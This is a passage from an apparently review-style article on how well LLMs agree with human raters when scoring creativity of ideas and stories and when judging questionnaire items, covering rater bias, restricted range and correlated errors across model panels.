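| GPT-4 | Prompted with a definition | .55 | .20 to .84 | 1 study of 5 |
| CLAUS | Smaller model, trained on ideas in 12 languages | .46 | .26 to .66 | 4 studies of 5 |

OCSAI was the best rater on the panel in two of the five studies. These results support the researchers' conclusion that an LLM can replace a single rater but not necessarily human ratings as a whole.

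The correlation with human ratings depended on the object as well as the scorer. OCSAI's was .91 for uses of a brick in one study and .43 for uses of car tyres in another. Human error explains little of the low correlations, because the averaged human ratings had reliabilities of .79 to .90, which would allow correlations of up to about .89 to .95. A better explanation is that the raters and participants were new. Earlier correlations of about .80 came from testing a trained scorer on held-back answers from the same dataset, so it had already learned how those raters scored.

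The LLMs also made coarser distinctions than their scales allowed. GPT-4's scale ran from 10 to 50, but it mostly used six values (10, 15, 20, 30, 35 and 50). OCSAI gave 38% of the German answers the same score, 2.3.

There is less evidence on children. Hadas, Avital-Lev and Hershkovitz, in *Validating AI-Based Scoring of Divergent Thinking in Elementary School Children*, used an LLM to score answers from 106 third and fourth graders. Its scores correlated strongly with human ratings of flexibility, the number of different kinds of idea a child produces.

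### Counting rare ideas

Researchers can also use an LLM to match similar ideas instead of rating their creativity. *MUSESCORER* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) used one to judge whether two people had given the same idea in different words, such as "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" for a brick. A program then scored each idea by its rarity.

For each new idea, the program finds the ten most similar groups of earlier ideas, and the LLM either puts the idea in one of them or starts a new group. An idea gets 3 points if at most 1% of participants gave it, 2 points if at most 3% did, 1 point if at most 10% did, and otherwise none. With 109 participants, these cutoffs are one, three and ten people. A participant's originality score for a task is the average of their ideas' points, and the task scores are added up.

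Two trained research assistants had sorted all 5,703 ideas in the main dataset into groups. Participants' scores based on the LLM's groups correlated .89 with those based on the first assistant's groups, while scores based on the two assistants' groups correlated only .77.

However, the LLM was not better than the assistants at sorting. On a measure of agreement beyond chance, its groups scored .59 against the first assistant's, while the two assistants' groups scored .66 against each other. The second assistant used much broader groups, about 231 per task compared with the first assistant's 400, which lowers the agreement between them. Each participant also gave about 52 ideas, so individual sorting errors largely averaged out, and a correlation of .89 for participants doesn't mean the LLM judged single ideas that accurately. The correlation also doesn't reflect the difference in level between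 the two sets of scores, which averaged 1.4 points on totals mostly between 4 and 10.

Rarity is a more objective measure than a creativity rating, but creativity is usually defined as both novelty and usefulness, and rarity captures only novelty. Eating a brick, for example, is a rare but useless suggestion. In four other datasets, participants' rarity scores correlated between .42 and .77 with human ratings of their ideas' creativity or originality, so the two measures overlap but aren't interchangeable.

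### Evidence from outside the ratings

*Investigating the Validity Evidence of Automated Scoring Methods for Divergent Thinking Assessments* compared how well human ratings and scores from five LLMs, including GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5, predicted external criteria, meaning other information about the participants. The 300 participants each completed five alternate uses tasks. Scores from the general-purpose LLMs predicted the criteria as well as human ratings did or slightly better, especially when a person's score came from their three best ideas.

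This is the most direct evidence that LLM scores could replace human ones on short ideas, because the comparison doesn't favor human ratings. But the slight advantage may be due to chance, since a correlation of .25 in 300 people has a standard error of about .05.

Outside measures of creativity are also weak. Bangash and colleagues correlated their rarity scores with several of them:

- Quality of the metaphors that participants made up: .17 and .25 in two datasets.
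- Openness to experience, a personality trait: .14 to .30 in three datasets, with the lowest value not statistically significant.
- Seeing oneself as creative: .34.
- Confidence in one's own creative ability: .29.

If an outside measure correlates only about .25 with any creativity score, a good scorer and a mediocre one will be hard to tell apart. People also rated the metaphors, so that criterion still depends on human judgment. And two scores can predict the same criterion for different reasons. If articulate people are more open to experience, an LLM that rewarded good phrasing would predict openness without measuring originality. The finding supports using LLM scores to compare groups in research more than using them to pick the single best idea.

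### Five-sentence stories

Models trained on human ratings also do well on very short stories. Luchini and colleagues used 2,635 stories in 11 languages. The writers had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and keep to five sentences. Human raters in each language scored the stories from 1 (very uncreative) to 5 (very creative). The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model that can run on an ordinary laptop, to predict the average rating. They added a final layer that converts RoBERTa's representation of a story into a number, rather than prompting the model for a written reply.

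The model's predictions correlated .81 with the human ratings on English stories it had not seen, and .80 on stories written for a set of three words that never appeared in training. A multilingual version's correlations ranged from .72 to .87 across the 11 languages. The averaged human ratings had a reliability of .75 to .88, so the highest correlation any scorer could be expected to reach was about .87 to .94.

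Length explains some of this. Word count alone correlated .55 with human ratings of the unseen English stories, accounting for 30% of the variance. The model accounted for 66%, so at least 36 percentage points came from something other than length, though other simple features, such as unusual vocabulary, may have contributed. The human raters evidently rewarded length or qualities that longer stories tend to have, and a model trained on their scores would learn to do the same.

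### ChatGPT on an expert panel

A prompted LLM has no such training on the panel's scores. Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 on 30 works by professionals in creative industries: ten drawings, ten arithmetic puzzles and ten stories. The story writers had fifteen minutes to write a story using ten given words, including "cow", "forgive" and "planet". Four judges had rated the works from 1 to 10 without a definition of creativity or a rubric, following the Consensual Assessment Technique. ChatGPT got the same instructions and saw all ten works of each kind together. The researchers repeated this 20 times in separate sessions.

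| | Alpha among the four judges | Rank correlation between ChatGPT and the judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | .90 | .89 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | .72 | .54 |
| Stories | .63 | .55 |

ChatGPT agreed best with the judges where they agreed best with each other. Addis and colleagues also put ChatGPT in each judge's seat in turn and recalculated alpha. For the stories, using ChatGPT's most typical session, the results were:

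| Judge removed | Alpha with the seat empty | Alpha with ChatGPT in the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | .66 | .76 |
| Judge 2 | .69 | .69 |
| Judge 3 | .42 | .52 |
| Judge 4 | .38 | .57 |

Replacing one judge with ChatGPT raised alpha above the original .63 in two cases and lowered it in the other two, for an average of .64. Addis and colleagues conclude that such a replacement does not reduce reliability. That fits the average, but the panel became less consistent when ChatGPT replaced Judge 3 or Judge 4. The judges were a mixed group of experts: two master's students, a postdoctoral economist and a professional theatre artist.

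Ten stories are too few to support a firm conclusion. The judges gave one story an average of 7.0, which tied it for second place. ChatGPT gave it a 4 in all 20 sessions and ranked it second from the bottom. Without that story, the rank correlation would be above .80 instead of .55.

### Two hundred stories and eleven qualities

The least favourable evidence comes from Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They collected 100 stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. Five recent LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote another 100 from different prompts on the same forum. Human readers and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had written none of the stories, then scored them from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told each story's author.

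Readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama gave them averages of 4.90 and 5.00. On the human stories, Llama's creativity scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of .23 with the readers' scores. The correlation was highest for elaboration, or richness of detail, at .31, and was .01 for surprise.

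The ceiling partly explains this poor result. An average of 4.90 means that the 100 human stories lost only ten points in total, so no more than about ten could have scored below 5 in a typical run. The correlation for creativity depends almost entirely on those few stories. Even if Llama had given a 4 to the ten stories that readers liked least and a 5 to the rest, tau would have been only about .43, assuming no ties in the readers' scores. The observed .23 is about half of that, so Llama's rare low scores did carry some information, but a scorer that gives 90% of stories the same mark is of little use for choosing between them.

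The ceiling doesn't explain the result for surprise. Llama's average for surprise was 4.77, so by the same reasoning tau could have reached about .60. With 100 stories, chance could move the observed tau by about .13 in either direction, so the true relation may be weak rather than absent.

The instructions may have caused some of the ceiling effect. A 5 meant "Excellent" on the readers' scale, but in Llama's prompt it meant clear, strong evidence of the quality. A competent but ordinary story can contain clear evidence of imagination without being excellent, so Llama may have followed its instructions correctly and still scored too high. Llama also rated one story at a time, whereas ChatGPT, in the study by Addis and colleagues, rated ten together, with scores from 3 to 8. Earlier work on job applications found that an LLM spread its ratings better when it could compare texts. But the two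 story studies used different models, so they cannot show how much comparing stories helped.

The readers' scores are also an uncertain standard. The 115 readers gave 441 sets of ratings, or 2.2 per story, and Tutone and colleagues do not report how well the readers agreed. If a single reader's reliability was .30, the average of 2.2 readers would have a reliability of about .49, and an ordinary correlation with that average could not be expected to exceed .70. If a single reader's reliability was .10, the limit would be .44. Tau also tends to be lower than an ordinary correlation for the same data. For normally distributed scores without ties, a tau of .23 corresponds to a correlation of about .35, which would be weak if the limit is .70 but quite good if it is .44.

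Translation could also have hidden differences in style between the human and AI stories. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian as well as its original language. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, and each AI writer translated its own. Readers who chose Italian therefore read LLM prose in both cases.

Tutone and colleagues also compared each kind of rater's creativity scores with their scores for other qualities. Readers' creativity scores correlated mainly with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. Llama's were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise. Llama may therefore have given higher creativity scores to stories with more visible detail, but the comparison is uneven because Llama scored each quality in a separate prompt, to stop one score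 from influencing the next. The readers scored whole stories on all the qualities, so a general liking for a story could have raised all their scores together. Llama's creativity scores also varied so little that a strong correlation with any other score was unlikely.

Another test, which did not depend on readers, used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text. Llama gave stories with higher perplexity lower scores for originality and novelty, although one might expect a model to rate less predictable wording as more original. Readers also slightly preferred more predictable prose, especially when rating effectiveness. This suggests that smooth prose helped a story on every quality, but it doesn't prove that Llama penalised originality, because unpredictable wording can come from clumsy writing as well as from a fresh idea.

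### Self-preference and labels

Llama's higher scores for AI stories show a preference for text by other LLMs, whose style probably resembles Llama's in some ways. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, although Llama wrote none of the stories.

A higher score for AI stories is not a bias if the stories are better. One way to separate the two is to subtract the readers' preference from the LLM's:

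extra preference = (LLM's score for AI stories − LLM's score for human stories) − (readers' score for AI stories − readers' score for human stories)

Tutone and colleagues' averages give the following figures:

| Quality | Readers' preference for AI stories | Llama's preference for AI stories | Extra preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
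| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Value | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.23 |

Llama's scores favoured AI stories more than readers' scores did on nine of the eleven qualities. For novelty, the extra preference was about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For creativity, Llama gave the human stories 4.90 out of 5, so it could score the AI stories at most 0.10 higher. Because of this limit, it is misleading that Llama showed no extra preference in points. Relative to the spread of each rater's scores, Llama's preference was about a third of a standard deviation and the readers' about an eighth.

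This calculation treats the readers' preference as the true difference in quality, which someone who doubts ordinary readers will not accept. It also can't tell whether an LLM favours its own writing in particular. For that, researchers need at least two models that each write stories and rate both sets. Suppose Model A gives its own stories 4.5 and Model B's 4.0, while Model B gives A's stories 4.2 and its own 4.3. Both the quality of the stories and the harshness of the raters cancel out in this sum:

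(4.5 − 4.0) − (4.2 − 4.3) = 0.6

The two models' ratings favour their own stories by a total of 0.6 points, an average of 0.3 per model. If both models rated A's stories half a point higher than the other model's, the total would be zero. Tutone and colleagues had five writers but only one rater, so they could not make this comparison.

Being told who wrote a text may also sway raters. To measure this, researchers show the same story to different people with the label "human", the label "AI" or no label. If a story averages 3.6 with the human label, 3.2 with the AI label and 3.5 with none, the labels make a difference of 0.4 points, of which 0.3 is a penalty for the AI label. Comparing ratings of correctly labelled human and AI stories would mix the effect of the label with any real difference in quality. Researchers can run the same test on an LLM.

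Such effects are likely in both kinds of rater, since artists' stated ages swayed students' ratings of collages and a famous backer's name swayed an LLM's assessment of a business model. Tutone and colleagues hid the source from both the readers and Llama, so labels cannot explain why the two disagreed, although some readers may have guessed the source from the style. Addis and colleagues told ChatGPT, correctly, that people had made all the works. This could have affected the general level of ChatGPT's scores, which were higher than the judges', but it gave no work an advantage over another.

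### Other models, tasks and definitions

*Art or Artifice?* (2024), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, is the best-known early test of LLMs on stories. It adapted a standard creativity test to fiction and had experts apply it. LLM stories scored much lower than professional ones. LLMs also did badly as raters, and Bangash and colleagues cite the study as evidence that LLM and human judgments of creativity correlate little or not at all.

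A later result from the same material looks much better. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, combined eight tests of LLM creativity and tested their LLM raters with the alternative annotator test, which checks whether an LLM agrees with the other raters about as closely as each person does. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, passed when compared with the experts on five of the measures from *Art or Artifice?*: originality of theme, thought and form, variety of perspective, and the ending.

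Newer models may explain some of this improvement, but the selection of results also explains some of it. If an LLM rater failed, Hou and colleagues tried another model, then the average of two models, then the original study's method. They dropped a measure if no rater passed or if people agreed too little (a kappa below .40). Every subjective measure left in the collection therefore has an LLM rater that passes. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it gives little evidence of how often an LLM would pass on a new measure of creativity. A rater can also pass despite a low correlation, as Mistral's results on news summaries showed.

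Two studies of Persian literary writing show how much agreement between LLMs and people depends on the definitions and raters used. Both studies used the same 200 texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. Most were a single sentence about a theme such as love or despair. In the first study, *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025), two annotators discussed practice examples and then answered twelve questions about each text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with their average scores ranged from .39 to .69 (ICC), depending on the quality being rated and on who had written the text. The researchers judged this good enough to use Claude as their only rater. GPT-4o did as well as Claude or better on some qualities, but its agreement with the annotators on the fluency of human texts was −.26, and it tended to score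 the GPT-3.5 texts above the human ones.

All three researchers also worked on the second study, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, which reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Five annotators rated the same texts on a three-point scale, and seven LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions. The average rank correlations with the annotators were:

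| Quality | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | .40 | .40 |
| Elaboration | .35 | .33 |
| Creativity | .34 | .20 |
| Fluency | .30 | .36 |
| Emotion | .20 | .09 |
| Attractiveness | .07 | .07 |

The studies' results differ partly because they use "fluency" differently. It meant correct and natural Persian in the first study and variety of ideas in the second, so an LLM could judge one well and the other badly. The statistics differ too, and a three-point scale leaves many ties. Even so, someone who read only the first study would trust Claude with these texts, unlike someone who read only the second.

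Modarres and colleagues also tried adding rated examples to the prompt, letting several models vote and having models debate, but none of these brought consistent improvement. When they asked a model to compare each text with a reference text instead of scoring it alone, the result depended heavily on which reference they chose. Simple word statistics, such as vocabulary variety, agreed with the annotators on originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best LLM did without examples.

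### Why results for ideas and stories differ

Length alone doesn't explain the split between ideas and stories. LLMs agreed poorly with people on most qualities of the Persian texts, which are only a sentence long, while a trained model's scores for the five-sentence stories matched people's very well.

How narrow the construct is explains more of the difference in agreement. Scoring a use for a brick mainly requires judging whether it is unusual and whether it would work. A reader of a story also responds to its characters, mood and ending, and may weigh them differently from other readers. The Persian results fit this explanation because text length stayed the same while the quality being rated changed, and agreement was highest for originality and close to zero for attractiveness. MuseScorer's success also fits, since deciding whether two ideas are the same is an even narrower judgment.

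Training on human ratings probably matters more for stories than for ideas. The trained scorer for five-sentence stories reached about .80, while Llama, given only a definition, reached a tau of .23 on longer stories. For German ideas, the best trained scorer beat GPT-4 by only .66 to .55. But no study in this group ran a trained and a prompted scorer on the same stories, so differences in the texts and raters may account for part of the gap for stories. The training ratings also have to suit the scorer's intended use, because a scorer trained on one laboratory's five-sentence stories learns what those raters liked and may do much worse on a magazine's submissions.

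Restricted range makes agreement look worse when the texts are alike in quality. If r is the correlation in a varied set of texts and u is the share of the original spread that remains in a more uniform set, the new correlation is:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If an LLM's scores correlate .60 with people's in a varied set, the correlation falls to .35 in a set where the LLM's scores have half the spread. This effect is called restricted range. Creativity tests usually include many dull answers that everyone scores low, and the German study suggests that such answers raise agreement. A set of competent stories from five leading LLMs has few obvious failures. The Reddit stories probably varied more, so restricted range is a better explanation for the poor results on AI stories than for Llama's failure to match readers on surprise.

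Surface polish may mislead LLMs more on stories, because a story has more room for it. Llama's preference for detailed, predictable prose supports this. People also reward some of the same features. Word count correlated with human ratings of the five-sentence stories at .26 to .63, depending on the language, and Tutone and colleagues' readers rated AI stories as significantly more elaborate than human ones. Unlike Llama, those readers did not treat the extra detail as proof of novelty. They rated the AI stories 0.37 points higher than the human ones on elaboration and 0.15 points higher on novelty, while Llama rated them 0.14 and 0.70 points higher.

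The choice of raters affects all of these comparisons. The German raters and the raters of the five-sentence stories had instructions on what to look for, which makes their ratings easier to predict. Tutone and colleagues deliberately recruited varied members of the public, and *Art or Artifice?* used experts. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, published poets and students disagreed widely about the same poems, so an LLM that matched one group would have to disagree with the other. Low agreement with an average of 2.2 members of the public per story and high agreement with trained research assistants are therefore both weak evidence about how well an LLM would predict a panel of editors.

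## LLM ratings in building psychological scales

LLMs have matched human raters best on narrow judgments, and deciding whether a one-sentence questionnaire item fits a written definition is one of the narrowest. Psychologists need this judgment whenever they build a scale, a set of items whose answers combine into one score, such as a score for extraversion. They define the construct they want to measure, write more items than they need, and ask judges which ones fit. They then drop the weak items, give the rest to a trial group, and check whether the answers are consistent with one another and whether the scores relate to other measures as expected. The trial group never sees the items that the judges reject, so psychologists don't find out whether any of those were good.

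### How judges rate items

In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed that each judge should call an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. With N judges, the content validity ratio is:

CVR = (number who say "essential" − N/2) / (N/2)

If eight of ten judges say "essential", the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. The ratio runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when half the judges say "essential". Whether 0.6 is high enough depends on the size of the panel. If ten judges each decided by coin toss, eight or more would say "essential" about 5.5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. A researcher who wants to keep the probability of reaching the threshold by chance below 5% therefore needs nine votes out of ten.

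The content validity index is the share of judges who rate an item as relevant, usually with a 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. If 8 out of 10 judges do so, the index is 0.80. Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026) used 0.80 as their threshold in *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*.

A scale item can fit the definition of a neighbouring construct as well as it fits its own. *Content Validation Guidelines* used two methods to check 112 published scales for this problem, with 6,240 online workers as judges. In one method, judges assign each item to the definition it fits best. In the other, they rate how well it fits each of several definitions. Suppose "I like to take charge" is meant to measure extraversion, and 12 of 20 judges assign it there while 8 assign it to dominance. Extraversion leads by only 4 votes out of 20, so the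 item separates the two constructs poorly.

### LLMs as item judges

*Are LLMs better expert judges?* had eleven LLMs rate whether items were relevant to a construct, including planted items that did not belong. The researchers queried each model repeatedly, treated its answers as a panel, and compared these panels with panels of psychology students and academic experts. Several LLM panels, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had almost perfect internal agreement and identified the planted items better than the human panels did.

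The planted items make this stronger evidence than agreement with experts, who could be wrong too. But the items were only distantly related to the construct. Noticing that "I prefer tea to coffee" doesn't belong in an extraversion scale takes attention more than expertise, and human judges may have missed such items through carelessness. A closer item, such as "I like to take charge", would be a harder test. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend using LLM ratings to complement experts, not replace them.

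Jean-Charles Pillet, Kai Larsen and colleagues describe their more specialised tool, RATER, in *AI-Augmented Content Validation in Behavioral Research* (MIS Quarterly, 2026). RATER is a free website that evaluates whether a scale's items match their construct, differ from other constructs and cover every aspect of the definition. It therefore helps distinguish neighbouring constructs, which the distant planted items did not test. Its two AI models draw on scales from 2,443 journal articles in eight disciplines, and six studies supported its accuracy and usefulness.

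One risk is that published scales are an imperfect guide to good items. Pillet and colleagues say that researchers rarely validate the content of their scales, because doing so is costly and requires expertise. A tool that learns from those scales may reproduce their flaws. But if most researchers consult no judges, RATER doesn't have to match an expert panel to be an improvement.

### Finding flaws in survey questions

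Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026), in *Survey question evaluation at scale*, tested whether LLMs notice flaws in how survey questions are written. They used the Question Appraisal System, a checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions about problems such as vague wording or missing answer options. Students on a questionnaire design course wrote 118 draft questions and applied the checklist to their own work. GPT-4 and an expert then evaluated the same questions. GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the expert 12.1.

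GPT-4 flagged only 22% of the problems the expert flagged, while the students flagged 37%. It often missed double-barrelled questions, which ask about two things at once ("Are you satisfied with your pay and hours?"). It also missed many questions that tempt people to give a socially acceptable answer.

GPT-4 was already an old model when Roberts and colleagues ran it in September 2025. In May 2026 they gave 30 of the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second novice and two more experts also evaluated the same 30 questions.

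| Judge | Average problems flagged per question |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Two sets of novices | 6.4 and 6.5 |
| Three experts | 7.3, 10.6 and 11.3 |

Claude detected nearly as many problems as the novices, so the finding that LLMs detect fewer problems than novices depends mostly on GPT-4. Of the flaws the first expert flagged as likely to bias people's answers, Claude also flagged 62%, compared with 21% for GPT-4, 42% for the novices and 67% for the other experts.

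Roberts and colleagues don't treat the first expert's judgments as ground truth, because the checklist may encourage people to flag trivial problems and the three experts agreed on only 72% of decisions. The LLMs agreed with the experts on 69%, and with each other on 83%. An expert needed about 15 minutes per question, or nearly 30 hours for all 118, while an LLM took less than a minute per question. An LLM could therefore do a useful first check, but a researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have missed most of the problems the first expert noticed.

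### Why ten runs are not ten judges

Each LLM panel in *Are LLMs better expert judges?* was a single model, so all its runs could repeat the same mistake. If the errors of n judges have the same variance V and correlate at r, the error variance of their average is V × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m judges with unrelated errors, it is V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

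Ten runs whose errors correlate at 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges (10/9.55). Adding more runs barely helps, because the equivalent number of judges can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.053 here.

This matters for the content validity ratio, which reaches its maximum of 1.0 if ten runs of one model all call an item essential. Ten judges who each decided by tossing a coin would all call the item essential about once in 1,000 tries, but a single judge's coin toss counted ten times would give the same result half the time. Entering ten runs of one model as ten judges is close to counting one toss ten times.

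In the formula, r is the correlation between judges' errors, not between their ratings. Two flawless judges would agree perfectly without sharing any errors, so high agreement between runs does not prove that r is high. Measuring r requires items with trusted answers, including some hard enough for the judges to get wrong. Planted items that the best models nearly always identify reveal little about the errors those models share on difficult items.

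### Panels of different models

Boone and colleagues used three LLMs, each with an assigned persona, alongside human panels. Different models should make more varied errors than repeated runs of one model, but two studies of other tasks suggest that they still make many of the same errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors correlated at .39 on average, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Errors correlated nearly as strongly between models from different developers (.39) as between models from the same developer (.44). The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.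 On a second set, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

People share errors too. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 judges, assuming that the annotators are interchangeable. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because the standard was their majority judgment. If the models consistently read an ambiguous sentence in a different but reasonable way, this counted as a shared error. But ambiguity can't fully explain the models' shared errors, because the nine models still counted as only 2.7 judges on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

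Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLMs choose the better of two chatbot answers, and checked the choices against reference answers. They compared small open models with the strongest commercial ones:

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, each with two prompts | .18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
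| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | .56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six commercial and five open models | .19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had far more independent judges than the three commercial models but was slightly less accurate, because it included weaker judges. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the commercial models were much less accurate than on the first, and the mixed panel outperformed them, 71.3% to 68.0%. Variety therefore seems most useful when no single model is very good at the task.

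The correlation of .56 may overstate how closely the best models' errors are related. Suppose that 4% of the reference answers are wrong and that three models each make independent mistakes on 4% of the questions. All three will usually disagree with the wrong reference answers, and these disagreements will count as shared errors. The models will appear about 92% accurate, with errors that correlate at .46, although their real errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the reference answers barely changed the correlation among the open models, but those models made so many mistakes that a few bad reference answers would matter less.

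Neither study involved questionnaire items, so these correlations can't be used directly in a content validity calculation. If the errors of item judges correlated at .39, three different models would provide as much information as 1.7 independent judges. That is better than ten runs of one model, but well short of the usual panel of five or ten experts. Adding a few human experts might help more than adding more models, because people are likely to make different mistakes. Kohli names mixed panels of humans and LLMs as an open question.

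### Scales that an LLM fills in

An LLM can also rate a text on a scale's items. In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025) used this method to measure how engaged patients were in psychotherapy. They automatically transcribed 1,131 recorded sessions with 155 patients and split the transcripts into 4,574 segments. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rated each segment from 0 to 100 on 120 items, with no human raters. One item was about how consistently the patient completed homework from therapy.

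The researchers first removed items with poor statistical properties, such as scores that hardly varied. They ranked the rest by how strongly their scores correlated with questionnaires that patients and therapists filled in, and averaged the top eight into an engagement score.

The scale's reliability was .953. This figure measures how consistent the eight ratings are with one another, not whether a person or another LLM would give the same ratings. All eight came from Llama, so a halo effect in its ratings would raise the figure. The choice of items would also raise it, because the researchers kept only items that correlated strongly with the rest of the pool, and several of the final eight are near-synonyms.

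They also tested whether one underlying quality could explain the correlations among the eight items. Two of the main measures of fit were good (a CFI of .968 and an SRMR of .022), but the RMSEA, which should be at most .08, was .108. Eberhardt and colleagues cite evidence that the RMSEA exaggerates misfit in small models like this one. The high RMSEA could also arise because the three items about homework have something in common beyond engagement.

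The better evidence comes from outside the transcripts:

| Outside measure | Who supplied it | Correlation with LLM score |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation for therapy | Patient | .41 |
| Quality of the therapeutic relationship | Therapist | .41 |
| Quality of the therapeutic relationship | Patient | .38 |
| Effort between sessions | Therapist | .39 |
| Symptoms at session 25 | Patient | −.30 |

These correlations are moderate, but patients' and therapists' ratings of their relationship correlated at only .42, so Llama's scores were about as closely related to each side's ratings as those ratings were to each other. The outside measures still come from people, but they record what patients and therapists experienced, not how a rater would score the transcript. Pimentel and Meyer similarly checked Rorschach scores against a personality questionnaire, but they also had human codes for comparison.

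Choosing eight items out of 120 because they correlate with the outside measures inflates those correlations, since some items will correlate well by chance. Eberhardt and colleagues therefore repeatedly chose the items using two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The score was still related to every outside measure, although some of the estimates were imprecise. Reliability fell only to .947, but model fit worsened, with an RMSEA of .135.

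The selection also narrowed the construct. The theory behind the scale counts patients' bond with their therapist and their effort during sessions as part of engagement, but five of the eight chosen items are about homework or other effort between sessions. Those items predicted the outside measures best, perhaps because patients who do their homework talk about it. A panel judging content validity could have pointed out that the scale leaves out much of the definition of engagement. Statistical selection can't reveal this because it only tests how well items predict.

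*A Novel Framework for Augmenting Rating Scale Tests with LLM-Scored Text Data* (Watson, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) added LLM scores to an existing questionnaire. Chinese secondary-school students answered a 19-item depression scale, wrote an essay and completed 12 sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored each of these 13 texts for depression with four prompts. For each text, the researchers kept the score that added the most information about the student's depression. They used no human ratings of the texts.

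Among 231 students whose data was not used in the selection, the LLM scores added up to as much information as 6.3 questionnaire items. The combined test also explained more of the variation in students' reports of suicidal intent than the questionnaire alone did. With artificial students, the gain was equivalent to as many as 16 items, but that result is less convincing because an LLM wrote their texts from profiles that included each student's level of depression, which may have made the texts easier to score than real ones.

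This approach relies on the questionnaire instead of human raters' opinions of the texts. But if some students hid their depression when answering the items and revealed it in their essays, the scores of an LLM that detected it would differ from the questionnaire's and so could look less informative.

### What only respondents can show

Judges can say what an item appears to measure, but not how people will answer it. Stanton (2026), in *Mini-review*, cites studies in which AI-written items looked valid but failed statistical tests. A relevant item may still be useless because nearly everyone agrees with it, or because it is so similar to another item that it adds nothing. Watson and colleagues dropped one of their original 20 questionnaire items because answers to it depended too closely on answers to another.

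An item can also work differently in different groups. Suppose 60% of women but only 30% of men agree with "I cry easily", even though both groups have the same overall level of depression. The item will make depressed men look healthier than they are. A judge might suspect this, but measuring the difference requires answers from both groups. Similarly, researchers can test whether a flaw listed in the Question Appraisal System affects answers by giving half of their respondents the original question and half a corrected version.

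LLMs can predict some of these results. Austin, Crawley and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to predict how nine scales would correlate with other measures, and the predictions were about as accurate as those of experts. The data already existed, so the models might have seen some of the results in training. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, ruled this out by testing their predictions on new data. According to Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025), which reviewed the plan, none of the data existed before it accepted the plan.

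Such predictions could help researchers decide which items to try out first. They are probably least reliable for groups that the training data represent poorly, and Stanton cites evidence that LLMs have difficulty simulating the answers of minority groups. Respondents can also answer in unexpected ways. Watson and colleagues' depression scale ran from 0 to 10, but many of the students chose mostly 0 or 10, and some chose only those two numbers. No one could have found this problem by reading the items, and the researchers had to reduce every answer to high or low.
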